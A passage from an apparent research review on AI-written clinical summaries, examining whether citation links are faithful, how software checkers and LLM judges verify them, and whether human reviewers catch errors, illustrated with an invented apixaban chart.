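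All of these experiments used short factual questions, mostly about things a model could have learned from Wikipedia. None used summaries of patient records or accident reports. Abbas and colleagues found that one 7-billion-parameter model answered from memory in 13.2% of cases where it could give the fact without any passages, but in only 2.9% of cases where it couldn't. A model can't have memorised the date on which a particular patient stopped apixaban, so it should be less likely to answer from memory there than when giving a standard dose or a typical course of treatment. This is an inference that nobody has tested in clinical summaries. The models are also small by current standards, so the rates may not apply to today's best ones.

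### Do the linking methods settle it?

Selecting source passages before writing narrows down where a sentence's content could have come from, but doesn't prove that the model used the passage it cites. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) describes a system that selects passages from the source, sorts them into groups and writes each sentence from one group. If the model receives only DN-07:s13 for a sentence, it can't take anything directly from the clinic note. But as *LAQuer* (2025) points out, the model also receives the sentences it has already written, so a detail from an earlier group can carry over. It can also draw on what it learned in training. If it receives the full source text as well, as in Track-Then-Sum, selecting passages first doesn't rule out any of that text.

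Attention weights don't settle this question either. Yan and colleagues' high scores measure how well attention finds supporting sentences, not whether the model used them. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) comes closer by learning which attention heads best predict how removing a source changes the output. *OmniTrace* (2026) applies attention-based links to text, images, audio and video, and also uses tests of cause and effect as its main evaluation.

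Removing a source has its own weaknesses as a test. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) removes one document at a time and generates the answer again. If the answer changes, the document probably mattered. If it stays the same, the document may still have made the model more confident in the same words. When three notes contain the same copied sentence about apixaban, removing one of them may change nothing, even if the model relied on it. This would happen often in a hospital chart, since copied and templated text made up nearly half of the Stanford notes. Abbas and colleagues found that removing passages one at a time was only slightly better than guessing at distinguishing answers based on the passages from answers based on the model's memory.

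Researchers can also examine the model's internal calculations. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers to recognise whether a model was reading a name from its input or recalling it. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1. However, the model could get the name in only one of these ways in each training example, and in ordinary use the record and the model's memory often agree. The classifiers also can't identify which sentence the model used.

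van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B decides whether to add a citation at all. They ran each question with a relevant document and again with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other. The decision depended strongly on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal state at the answer itself mattered less than they had expected. They suggest that citing may run in parallel with answering, but they did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't confirm this. If models choose between clinical notes in a similar way, a shared name would be a poor guide, because many notes in a chart mention the same drug.

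### Does it matter to a reviewer?

A reviewer can usually judge whether a statement is right without knowing whether the model used the source it cites. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that if a different model had produced the same output, the same sources would still support it. For example, a reviewer who compares "Apixaban was restarted" with sentence 13 can reject the statement without knowing anything about the model. Links that software adds after the summary is written can therefore be useful, even though they can't show what the model relied on.

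Khan and Bhuyan disagree. They argue that even a careful reader who checks the citation won't catch post-rationalization, because the cited passage contains the expected words. Their own example suggests that a careful reader would catch it, since a plot summary of a cartoon that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't support a statement about *The Dark Knight*. Such a reader would miss post-rationalization only when the cited passage does support the statement, and then the reader has not accepted an unsupported claim.

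The better reason to care about faithfulness is that some statements are never checked. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) argue that people should be able to judge an answer by the credibility of its sources, which works only if the model used them. Clinicians want to check only part of a summary, so for the rest they depend on how the model produced it. A model that fills in the standard dose from memory will be right for most patients, and a reviewer who samples those summaries will find correct statements with good links. But the dose will be wrong for a patient whose note lists 2.5 mg instead.

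Someone investigating such an error does need to know what the model used. It may have misread the right note, copied the dose from an older one or relied on memory, and each cause needs a different remedy. If the hospital has kept the input, the instructions and the exact model, the investigator can use the method of Abbas and colleagues by changing the dose in the note and running the summary again. If the summary still gives 5 mg, the dose probably didn't come from that note. The investigator has to change every copy of the dose in the chart, because any copy left unchanged could supply the old value, as the passage titles did in the first version of the experiment. Several runs may be necessary if the software's output varies between runs.

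The same caution applies when a hospital describes a statement as "derived from" a record. A log can show that the model received version 1 of DN-07, and a reviewer can confirm that sentence 13 supports the statement, but neither shows that the model used sentence 13 to write it. Unless the hospital has tested that connection, it should record only that the model received the note and that the sentence supports the statement.

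## Can software check the links before a person does?

Software can run several checks on a linked statement before a reviewer sees it. Some have a definite answer, such as whether DN-07 has a sentence 13. Others require a judgement about meaning, which software sometimes gets wrong. The definite checks should run first, because they take almost no computing time and nobody has to interpret the result.

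### Checks with a definite answer

The examples below come from the invented apixaban chart. Every statement in the last column is wrong or unsupported but still passes the check.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The identifier exists | A link to DN-70, which isn't in the chart | "Apixaban was restarted [DN-07:s2]", although sentence 2 is about diet |
| The quotation matches the source | A quotation that reads "Restart apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily" | "Apixaban was restarted", next to an exact copy of sentence 13 |
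| Numbers, dates, drug names and units agree | "Restart apixaban 50 mg twice daily [DN-07:s13]" | "Apixaban was restarted on 2 March [DN-07:s12]", although sentence 12 gives that date for the pause |

When a model types out a quotation, software has to compare it with the source. This check isn't needed if software fetches the quotation itself, because the quotation will match. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen LLMs answer 222 synthetic questions from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and back up each claim with a copied quotation. Every quotation from Gemini 3.8 Flash was an exact copy. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, only 44.8% were exact, and 69.0% passed when the software also accepted small differences in formatting and an ellipsis in the middle.

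A quotation can hide a condition by using an ellipsis or by stopping early. "Restart apixaban 5 mg twice daily on 6 March" is an exact copy of the first nine words of sentence 13, but it leaves out "if no bleeding". Showing the reviewer the whole sentence avoids this.

Comparing numbers and names is less certain. The software has to match 0.5 g with 500 mg and the brand name Eliquis with apixaban. It may also flag a correct statement, such as "the planned restart was four days after the pause", because the number four appears in neither source sentence.

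"Apixaban was restarted after endoscopy [DN-07:s13]" passes all three checks because the cited sentence exists, the stored quotation is exact, and the drug name matches (the statement contains no numbers). To catch this error, software has to compare the meaning of the statement with the meaning of the cited sentence.

### Splitting a sentence into claims

Most systems first have an LLM split each summary sentence into claims and then check the claims one by one. The split can introduce errors of its own. Suppose a summary contains this sentence, with the wrong date:

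> "The hospital planned to restart apixaban 5 mg twice daily on 8 March if there was no bleeding [DN-07:s13]."

A careless split could leave out the date and produce only three claims: the hospital planned to restart apixaban, the dose was 5 mg twice daily, and the restart depended on the absence of bleeding. All three are correct, so the sentence would pass even though its date is wrong.

Losing a condition is just as risky. If the summary had wrongly made the restart depend on a blood test, a split that dropped the condition would hide that mistake too. The split could also turn "if there was no bleeding" into a separate claim, "there was no bleeding". The checker would rightly find no support for it, but the summary doesn't contain that claim.

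*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. A summary listed several tests, including a chest X-ray, CT scans and an echocardiogram, and then several conditions they had ruled out. The LLM produced the claim that the echocardiogram showed no infection around the eyes. An echocardiogram is an ultrasound of the heart, so it couldn't have shown whether there was one.

Splitting a summary into whole sentences leaves some that can't be checked. In the *VeriFact* study, 19.8% of the sentences in doctor-written summaries were unusable for checking, mostly because they were incomplete or vague. Some were questions or instructions, which are neither true nor false. When an LLM rewrote the text as claims, only 0.4% of the claims were unusable.

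Sentence 13 of DN-07 is an instruction of this kind. *VeriFact* also rewrites the patient's record as claims. If an LLM rewrote sentence 13 as "the patient restarted apixaban on 6 March", the false summary would match that false claim and pass the check. Giving the checker the original sentence is safer.

Software can easily detect some of these losses by listing every number, date and drug name in the summary sentence, along with words such as "if", "not" and "unless", and checking that each appears in at least one claim. A fixed format for claims also helps. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a system that stores each claim in four fields: entity, attribute, value and time. An empty time field would show that a date may be missing. A system for clinical plans would need a fifth field for conditions.

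### Entailment models

An **entailment model** takes two texts and estimates whether the first establishes the second, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers call the task natural language inference (NLI). A good model should output "neither" when given sentence 13 and the claim "apixaban was restarted".

Chu and colleagues use such a model to score the MAPLE summaries of melanoma trials. They also had two people make the same judgements by hand for 160 summaries, all written by one LLM. The two people agreed on 91.7% of their judgements. The automatic and human scores for the share of claims that a cited sentence supports had a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean that both put the summaries in the same order. Replacing the entailment model with another changed that share by only 2.3 percentage points on average.

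These results suggest that entailment scores are useful for comparing summarising systems. They don't show how many unsupported claims the model passed or how many supported ones it rejected, and a reviewer needs to know both. The trial abstracts are also far shorter than a patient's chart.

*Faithful by Design* (2026) reports a much worse result for clinical-trial summaries. The correlation between a summary's mean entailment score and its rating for unsupported claims was close to zero (−0.058). The p-value implies a sample of only about 50, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. The paper attributes the result to entailment measuring whether a sentence is consistent with the source, not whether it came from the source. That isn't quite right, since a sentence about something the source never mentions should be classed as neither supported nor contradicted. Averaging may be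 part of the problem, because one invented sentence hardly changes the mean for a long summary. A checker for individual links should therefore report its result for every claim.

### Language models as judges

A developer can also give an LLM the claim, the source text and written instructions, and ask for a verdict. The instructions in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) define three labels: supported, contradicted and not addressed. The LLM may not use outside medical knowledge, so a plausible claim that the reference text doesn't mention counts as "not addressed". The instructions also treat certainty as part of the claim, so if the reference text raises pneumonia only as a possibility and the claim states it as a fact, the LLM must answer "contradicted".

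#### A test on hospital records

Chung and colleagues tested an LLM judge on the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified hospital data. Their system works in five steps:

1. It splits the summary into sentences or claims.
2. It does the same with the patient's notes.
3. For each summary statement, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant statements from the notes.
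4. An LLM judges whether these support the summary statement, fail to support it or don't address it.
5. The LLM gives a reason for its verdict.

In one example, a summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for putting a patient on a breathing tube. The judge rejected this because the nursing notes gave a procedure instead. The judge found support for 27 of the summary's 30 statements.

The researchers compared the system's verdicts with those of 25 clinicians. Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements, and a majority vote decided the reference label, with further review of difficult cases. The table shows the results for summaries written by an LLM.

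| Unit | System's agreement with the reference label | Clinicians' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

The abstract suggests that the system is better than the average clinician, but it compares the system's 92.7% on sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% on claims. The system's figure also measures agreement with the majority of clinicians, while the clinicians' figure measures agreement with each other. Two clinicians can both make mistakes, so they will disagree with each other more often than either disagrees with the majority. If each matched the correct label 94% of the time and their mistakes were independent, they would agree with each other only about 89% of the time on a yes-or-no question. On that assumption, the system did slightly worse than a typical clinician on claims and about as well on sentences.

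A program can also have high agreement but be poor at detecting errors. In the summary where 27 of 30 statements were supported, a program that always answered "supported" would agree with the system's verdicts 90% of the time and catch no errors.

The three clinicians often disagreed about the claims that matter most here, the ones in LLM-written summaries that at least one of them had labeled "not supported". Average agreement on these claims was 34%. A two-to-one vote gives 33%, because only one of the three possible pairs agrees. So when one clinician saw an error, the others usually didn't give the same label. Any error rate calculated for a checker depends on these uncertain labels.

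*VeriFact* searches the whole record, while a link check uses only the cited text. The two can give different answers, so a reviewer needs to know which one the software ran. For example, a link check should reject "Apixaban was restarted after endoscopy [DN-07:s13]", but a search of the record might accept it because the GP later stopped the drug, which suggests it had been restarted.

#### Exact quotations that don't prove enough

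Zhang and colleagues did test individual links. After checking that a quotation was genuine, they had DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge whether the quotations for a claim supported all of it. The judge saw only the question, the claim and the quotations. The results for four of the fourteen models show how much the last step matters:

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotations fully support | Claims with full support after a further search |
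|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week. The quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but didn't mention the twelfth week. Most failures were additions of this kind. Less often, a model strengthened a recommendation, applied it to more patients or presented an association as a cause. Across all fourteen models, the judge found only 2 contradictions among 7,049 claims with a genuine quotation.

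For the last column, the same judge looked for the missing evidence in the guideline sections the model had read, and usually found some. A failed check therefore often means that the link is incomplete, not that the statement is false. Software could run this search before involving a reviewer, and suggest the sentence to add.

Two of the researchers also labelled 70 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. Kappa was 0.858 between the judge and one researcher, 0.810 between the judge and the other, and 0.853 between the two researchers. This agreement is good, but the sample is small. Another judge, Grok 4.3, agreed less well with DeepSeek on the full set (0.647), so the percentages in the table depend partly on the choice of judge.

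### Checking citations to medical literature

Researchers have also built checkers for AI answers that cite published medical sources. SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, uses an LLM to test whether the web pages cited in a medical answer support it. According to Zhang and colleagues, at least half of the responses lacked full support. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that this also happened with models that retrieve documents before answering, and that valid links did not guarantee support. In VeriCite, a similar project that uses an entailment model, the cited source established only a minority of the claims.

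Other studies check only whether the reference is correct. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that 49.34% of the citations had fully correct bibliographic details. The study counted even a small typing error as a failure. It didn't check whether the cited papers supported the recommendations, so the share of usable citations could be lower.

Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a study by Shin and colleagues, who had three LLMs with web search write 270 reviews of cardiology topics. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The share of references with problems was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 77% of the errors, the PubMed number was real but belonged to a different article. Only 0.6% of the errors were invented papers.

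Shin and colleagues then tested an LLM-based checker on 270 references that experts had already assessed. It caught 60 of the 62 bad references, a **sensitivity** of 96.8%. It passed 98.6% of the 208 good ones (its **specificity**), which means it raised about 3 false alarms.

A number that leads to the wrong article is an identification error, although Yesil Science presents the problem as real papers cited for claims they never made. Software can often find this error by comparing the title in the reference with the title in PubMed. Deciding whether an article supports a sentence is much harder, and the 96.8% doesn't measure performance on that task.

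The method carries over to patient records better than the error rates do. A hospital can look up a record identifier such as DN-07 as easily as a PubMed number, and software that supplies the identifiers should prevent most mix-ups of this kind. Checking whether the source supports a claim is harder with a chart, because charts contain abbreviations, copied passages and later notes that supersede earlier ones, whereas a published paper has edited sentences and one final version. A checker that does well on guidelines may therefore do worse on clinic notes, so a hospital would have to test it on its own records.

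### What a pass is worth

Suppose software checks 1,000 statements, of which 50 are unsupported. It catches 80% of the unsupported statements and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. These rates are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags (30%) are real errors, so a flag is a reason to check the source rather than delete the statement. Of the 865 statements that passed, 10 (1.2%) are unsupported, compared with 5% of all statements before the check.

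Passing the software check makes an error less likely but doesn't rule it out. If errors are spread evenly, a summary with 20 statements that passed still has about a 21% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement. The remaining errors are also likely to be subtle, such as a qualifying condition left out, because the software has already caught the obvious ones.

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 1,000 statements were unsupported, the same checker would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so 7% of its flags would be right. Even the checker in the cardiology study would produce more false alarms in practice. About 95% of its flags were right in a test set where 23% of the references were bad. With the same error rates and 5% bad references, that would fall to about 78%.

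CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an audit that found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. A checker that wrongly flagged one good reference in a thousand would have produced about 97,000 false alarms. In an interview with Lin Zichen (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, described false alarms as the greatest technical difficulty. His team used several stages of checking, including an LLM screen, and had independent people review the results. The system's precision was 91%, so about one flag in eleven was still wrong.

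### When the writer and the checker are the same model

The *VeriFact* study used one model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write the summaries, split them into claims and judge those claims. The instructions differed at each step, but a model that treats "rule out pneumonia" as a diagnosis when writing a summary may make the same mistake when checking it.

Suppose a hospital adds a second checker to the one in the earlier calculation, with the same error rates, and sends a statement to the reviewer if either one flags it. If the two checkers make mistakes independently, the new one catches 8 of the 10 errors that the old one missed. If they miss the same errors, it catches none of the 10. However, independent mistakes also raise the number of false alarms from 95 to about 180.

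Using a model from another company should help, but it doesn't guarantee that the two models will make different mistakes, since models learn from much of the same text. Zhang and colleagues tried judges from other companies and found no sign that DeepSeek favoured its own answers. But an unbiased judge can still misunderstand a sentence in the same way as the model that wrote the summary. A check that works differently, such as looking up a dose in the medication table, is less likely to repeat the mistake.

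*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 audited an automatic evaluation system without seeing the system's labels. Claude rated the system's claim splitting at least 4 out of 5 for 19 of 20 summaries. The paper cautions that agreement between models can't replace validation by clinicians.

People can estimate how many errors the software misses by checking a random sample of the statements it passed. If a reviewer checks 300 and finds no errors, the true error rate among passed statements is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% a sample of that size would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. The reviewer should judge each statement before seeing the software's result. People can also check a sample of the flagged statements to estimate how many are false alarms.

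The clinicians in the *VeriFact* study spent 1,618 hours on their labels, or about two and a half minutes per label. At that speed, one person would need about 12 hours to check 300 statements, although a link to the right sentence should shorten the work. A hospital could reasonably do this before it introduces a checker and again whenever the model, instructions or note format changes.

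## Do links help people find errors?

A link prevents a mistake only if someone opens it, notices that the statement doesn't match the source, and corrects the statement. Links can help readers find far more errors in experiments, but people seldom open them in everyday use. Even a specialist can accept a wrong answer because of a source that only looks relevant.

### The Traceable Text study

The strongest evidence for links comes from a 2024 study by Kambhamettu and colleagues. They tested *Traceable Text*, an interface that highlights the matching source passage when a reader points at a claim. They recruited 21 people, 16 of them from a university-affiliated patient and family advisory council, with a median age of 60. One person didn't finish, so the results cover 20.

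Participants read medical notes next to AI summaries and answered questions about them. In the first part, every summary contained a real GPT-4 error. Some errors contradicted the note, and others added claims the note didn't support. In an example from the paper, the summary states that the doctor requested tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure. According to the note, her high blood pressure was stable and the doctor requested new values only for her cholesterol.

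Each participant answered two of these questions with links and two without. Each question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if the participant ticked all the right options and no wrong ones, so guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. In the second part, experts had checked the summaries and links beforehand.

| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summaries with errors | 70% | 12.5% |
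| Time per question, summaries with errors | 1.8 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Correct answers, expert-checked summaries | 90% | 75% |

The difference in the first row is very large (28 correct answers out of 40 versus 5 out of 40). The difference for the expert-checked summaries could be due to chance. People without links also had the short note, so they could have found the errors by reading it. They mostly didn't, yet they felt as confident in their answers as people with links.

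The study probably overstates how much links would help in practice, because each question directed the reader to the part of the summary that contained the error. Readers normally have to decide which sentences to check. In the last part of the study, participants read one of their own medical notes. Six started with the summary and used links to go back to the note, and only three of them tried every link.

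Experts reviewed 159 links and found that 129 were completely correct, 18 led to a passage with a slightly different meaning, and 12 were wrong. Most of the wrong links came from hallucinations in the summary. A link from an invented claim can still help if it leads to a passage that contradicts the claim. But the researchers warn that a link to an unrelated passage could make a false claim look well founded.

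Later studies are less clear about speed. In *Connecting the Dots* (2026), AI-generated links within documents improved people's answers but saved no significant time, possibly because readers found details sooner and then spent longer double-checking them. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a pilot in which physicians reviewed heart failure patients' charts using linked summaries. Frequent users of the summaries were faster and no less accurate, but the physicians chose how much to use them, so the frequent users might have been faster anyway. Neither the physicians' chart-review performance nor the high usability scores for the click-to-inspect screen shows how well they caught errors in the summaries.

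### Full document, passages or an explanation?

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared three kinds of evidence that software can show a reviewer. They recruited 162 US adults online and assigned 54 to each kind. Every participant judged 15 AI answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place or what it found.

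The model's original answers were all correct, so the researchers also had it write plausible wrong ones, which made up 30% of the answers on average. One of these placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

One group could open and search the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the question and the answer. The last group saw an LLM's explanation of why the answer was right.

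| | Full document | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy on all answers | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers detected | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Correct answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |
| Trust in the AI answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

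The paper shows error detection only as a chart, but the rates follow from the accuracy and acceptance figures. Accepting a correct answer raises both figures equally. Accepting a wrong answer raises only acceptance, and rejecting a wrong answer raises only accuracy. The gap between the two figures therefore gives the detection rate:

```
wrong answers detected = ½ × (1 + (accuracy − acceptance) / share of answers that are wrong)

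full document: ½ × (1 + (0.857 − 0.715) / 0.30) = 0.74
explanation:   ½ × (1 + (0.808 − 0.865) / 0.30) = 0.41
```

The groups had similar overall accuracy, and the differences could be due to chance. But people who read explanations accepted about 59% of the wrong answers. Their overall accuracy did not reflect this because most answers were correct and these readers hardly ever rejected a correct one.

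#### Why explanations misled people

Readers can compare an AI answer with a passage from the article, but an explanation gives them a verdict. The explanation group couldn't open the article to check that verdict. Irons and colleagues connect this with older research on automation. In that research, software that gathers information usually helped people, but software that recommends a decision made them worse at noticing its mistakes. The explanations also increased trust in the AI answers, although participants trusted the explanations no more than other groups trusted the passages or the article.

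The experiment's instructions made the problem worse. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. It sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead, and they kept those explanations. They told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer, but the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, produced both the answer and the explanation. The experiment therefore shows the danger of presenting a one-sided justification as an independent check. An explanation that gives the case for and against an answer might do less harm, and the researchers suggest testing this.

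#### Why passages were a workable compromise

Using passages instead of the full document reduced the time per judgement by 28%, and people who used them caught at least as many errors. But these people also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough evidence. In a hospital, wrongly rejecting a statement would waste time or remove a true statement from the summary.

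The full document may still be necessary for complex answers. For simple facts, such as a location, the kind of evidence shown made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal, the full-document group did best, but only its lead over the explanation group was statistically significant. A list can draw on many parts of an article, so three paragraphs may not cover it. A statement about how a patient's apixaban treatment changed over a year would have the same problem. A sensible design would show the linked passages first and let the reviewer open the whole record from there.

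The participants weren't clinicians, and news articles are much easier to read than patient charts. The researchers also excluded a participant's responses on an article if they had opened too little of the evidence. The results therefore show how well people judge answers when they look at the evidence, not how often they look.

### Automation bias

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer AI errors when correcting them took extra effort. The original study's findings are more complicated than this summary suggests.

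Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed each participant ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value supposedly extracted by an AI, and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the values, so they knew which were wrong. Depending on their group, participants who marked a value as wrong either had to type in the right one or could move on.

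People who had to type missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%), but the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. The extra work seems to have made them less willing to reject values, whether right or wrong.

People with favourable views of AI missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did starting with three wrong values in a row, though this might be expected to make people more careful.

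The kind of error mattered far more:

| Error in the AI value | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelled number, such as confused digits | 82% |
| Real value from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Value that broke one of the task's definitions | 31% |

Participants were good at spotting mismatches but poor at applying a rule. Reviewers of medical summaries may have the same difficulty. A mismatch between "50 mg" and "5 mg" is easy to see. But if a summary says "Apixaban was restarted" and the source record contains only an instruction to restart it, the reviewer has to recognise that the instruction doesn't prove anyone carried it out.

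Every value in the experiment carried an AI label, so the study can't separate trust in AI from the difficulty of the tables. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a more direct way to measure automation bias, by counting how often people abandon a correct initial judgement for the system's wrong one.

#### Are experts immune?

Experts may be less vulnerable to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of it in studies where specialists did realistic tasks than in studies where online workers judged unfamiliar material. Online workers also have less reason to make an effort. These differences are a fair objection to applying the results of Irons and Beck directly to hospitals.

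A later test with physicians shows that expertise doesn't remove the problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 exam questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI answer with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported the AI answer, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

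In 48 cases, a physician began with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. What happened next depended strongly on how the citations looked to the physician:

| Physician's rating of the citations | Kept the right answer | Gave it up |
|---|---|---|
| None supported the AI answer | 23 (92%) | 2 (8%) |
| At least one supported the AI answer | 8 (35%) | 15 (65%) |

These physicians still made errors after reading the citations, usually when a passage seemed to support the AI. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug but lack the evidence needed to answer the question.

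The comparison doesn't prove that the citations caused the physicians to switch, because physicians who were already unsure might have been more inclined to rate a passage as supportive. The numbers are also small, and nobody saw the AI answers without citations. Checking an exam answer against textbooks and guidelines requires more medical judgement than checking a summary against a chart. But the same weakness could easily affect a summary statement such as "Apixaban was restarted after endoscopy [DN-07:s13]", because sentence 13 mentions the right drug and a restart.

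Readers may also trust AI-written text less but still rely on it as much. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 researchers to edit AI-written text about scientific papers. The researchers had ordinary citations for one task and, for the other, an interface that matched individual claims with evidence and marked unsupported claims and omissions. With the detailed interface, they trusted the AI less but relied on its text just as much. They liked the idea of seeing evidence for each claim, but the added detail cluttered the screen and they had little time. More detailed links might therefore achieve little unless reviewers also have time to use them.

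### How often do people open links?

Most evidence on how often people open cited sources comes from outside medicine, and the rates are low. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked on one of its cited sources in only about 1% of visits. The count covers at most three sources per summary. Clinicians would probably check sources more often, because many web searches matter much less than a patient's medication.

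Even people asked to judge an answer may not open its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students assessed the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The researchers didn't mention the references, so the students decided for themselves whether to use them. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for pointing at a reference and 12% for clicking on one. Most satisfaction ratings were still above 4 out of 5. The study was small and preliminary, but it suggests that many people judge an answer by whether it sounds plausible.

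Comparable figures for clinicians are hard to find. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a tool at Duke Health that adds citations to every claim. Clicking a citation opens a card with the source note or data point. In 11 months, 2,635 users completed 80,465 tasks. The main results cover who used Scout, what they used it for and what it cost, but not how often anyone opened a card.

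A hospital could log link clicks itself, ideally together with any corrections that follow. The counts would need careful interpretation because a doctor who knows the patient well may have no reason to open a link to a familiar diagnosis, and a click doesn't prove that anyone read the passage.

### How many errors does a partial check find?

Suppose a summary has 40 sentences, one of which is wrong, and a reviewer checks 10 of them at random. The wrong sentence is equally likely to be any of the 40, so the chance that it is among the 10 is:

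```
10 / 40 = 25%
```

To have a 90% chance of including it, the reviewer would have to check 36 sentences. Stanford's summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported statements, so two errors may be a more realistic example:

```
chance of including at least one = 1 − (30/40 × 29/39) = 44%
chance of including both         = 10/40 × 9/39        = 6%
```

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every error they look at. If the reviewer instead detects errors at the rate of the passage group in the CSIRO experiment, the chance of finding a single error falls from 25% to about 20%. At the explanation group's rate, it falls to about 10%. Finding no errors in 10 sentences is therefore weak evidence that the other 30 are correct.

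Random checks are better suited to estimating a system's overall error rate, because ten sentences from each of 100 summaries add up to 1,000.

### Designing the review

#### Checking by risk

Reviewers can do better than chance by starting with the statements most likely to be wrong or to cause harm. Suppose 8 of the 40 sentences concern drugs, doses, allergies or new diagnoses, and there is a 60% chance that the error is in one of them. The reviewer checks all 8, plus 2 chosen at random from the other 32:

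```
0.60 + 0.40 × 2/32 = 62.5%
```

This is still 10 sentences, but they are two and a half times as likely to include the error. The 60% is invented, and the real benefit depends on how well the hospital knows where its errors occur. Checking a few of the other sentences at random helps find errors in places nobody expected.

Clinicians say they prefer to check what is important or surprising, but plausible errors don't look surprising. When clinicians tested a discharge-summary task in Scout, the model sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up incorrectly. According to Yeh and colleagues, only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical documentation could spot these errors. Duke changed the instructions so that Scout copies medication information word for word and does no dose calculations. Removing a source of error this way is more reliable than asking every user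 to watch for it.

The risk also depends on how many people will rely on an output. Duke lets clinicians save prompts for reuse. A clinician using their own saved prompt must personally check each result, but before a group of roughly 6 to 20 people can share a prompt, a team must evaluate at least 30 runs of it. Nobody had independently validated these thresholds by the time of the study.

Software can suggest where to look, but reviewers should also look elsewhere. In the omission study by Bedi and colleagues, the three clinicians independently picked out about half of the passages that the software flagged as missing from the summary. They also found omissions that the software hadn't flagged, which made up 22.3% of the total.

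#### Required checks

A hospital can require reviewers to open certain links before they approve a summary. This addresses low opening rates, but the dermatology study shows that even people who must rate every citation can accept a wrong answer. Requiring a click on all 40 sentences could also encourage people to click without reading. Some drug-safety teams have people check every AI output, which takes far more staff time.

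If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written correction, reviewers have a reason to approve. The results of Beck and colleagues suggest that reviewers would then miss more errors. Making both choices equally easy would be better, with the reviewer or a colleague writing the correction afterwards.

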